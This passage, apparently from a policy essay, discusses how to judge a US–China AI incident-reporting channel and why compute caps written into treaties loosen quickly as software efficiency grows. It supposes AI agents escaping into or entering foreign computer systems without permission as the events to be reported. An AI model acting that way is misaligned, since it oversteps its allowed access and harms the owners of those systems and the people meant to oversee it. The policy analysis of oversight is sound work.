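The number of reports sent through the channel needs to be compared with the number of publicly known accidents, because a year without reports could mean a year without accidents. If 12 escapes by AI agents into foreign systems became public in a year and the two governments had exchanged ten reports about them, the channel would be working. If they had exchanged only one, companies or officials would be avoiding it. Full compliance with an easy promise would not show that the agreement was getting stronger.

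The ozone agreement would have passed most of these tests by 1990. The 1963 test ban would have failed on scope, since the superpowers kept testing underground for decades. The US–China incident channel is too new to judge, but if it still has no published threshold by the end of 2027, it would look more like a substitute for a stronger agreement than a step toward one.

### Whether reviews can keep up with AI

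Even the ozone protocol's quick procedure would be slow for AI. Governments had to circulate a proposal six months before the meeting, and the London decision took another eight months to come into force. If software efficiency kept tripling every year, as it has historically, a cap would become about 3.6 times looser during those 14 months. With a review every five years, as under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, it would become 243 times looser between reviews.

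Governments could write the tightening into the text, so that the cap falls to a third of its previous level each year unless both agree otherwise. A cap that started at 10²⁶ operations would, by the fifth year, equal what about 95 H100 chips can do in 100 days, and inspectors would have little chance of finding so few chips. Limits on CFCs did not have this problem, because the factories did not shrink as the limits tightened. A timetable for AI could therefore work for perhaps two or three years, so the parties would need to start designing its replacement when they signed.

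A reporting agreement goes out of date more slowly, because its threshold can depend on what an AI agent does, such as entering a foreign computer system without permission, regardless of how the developer trained it. Officials could review the wording every three months. Between reviews, either government could add a new type of event to its own reports and invite the other to do the same.
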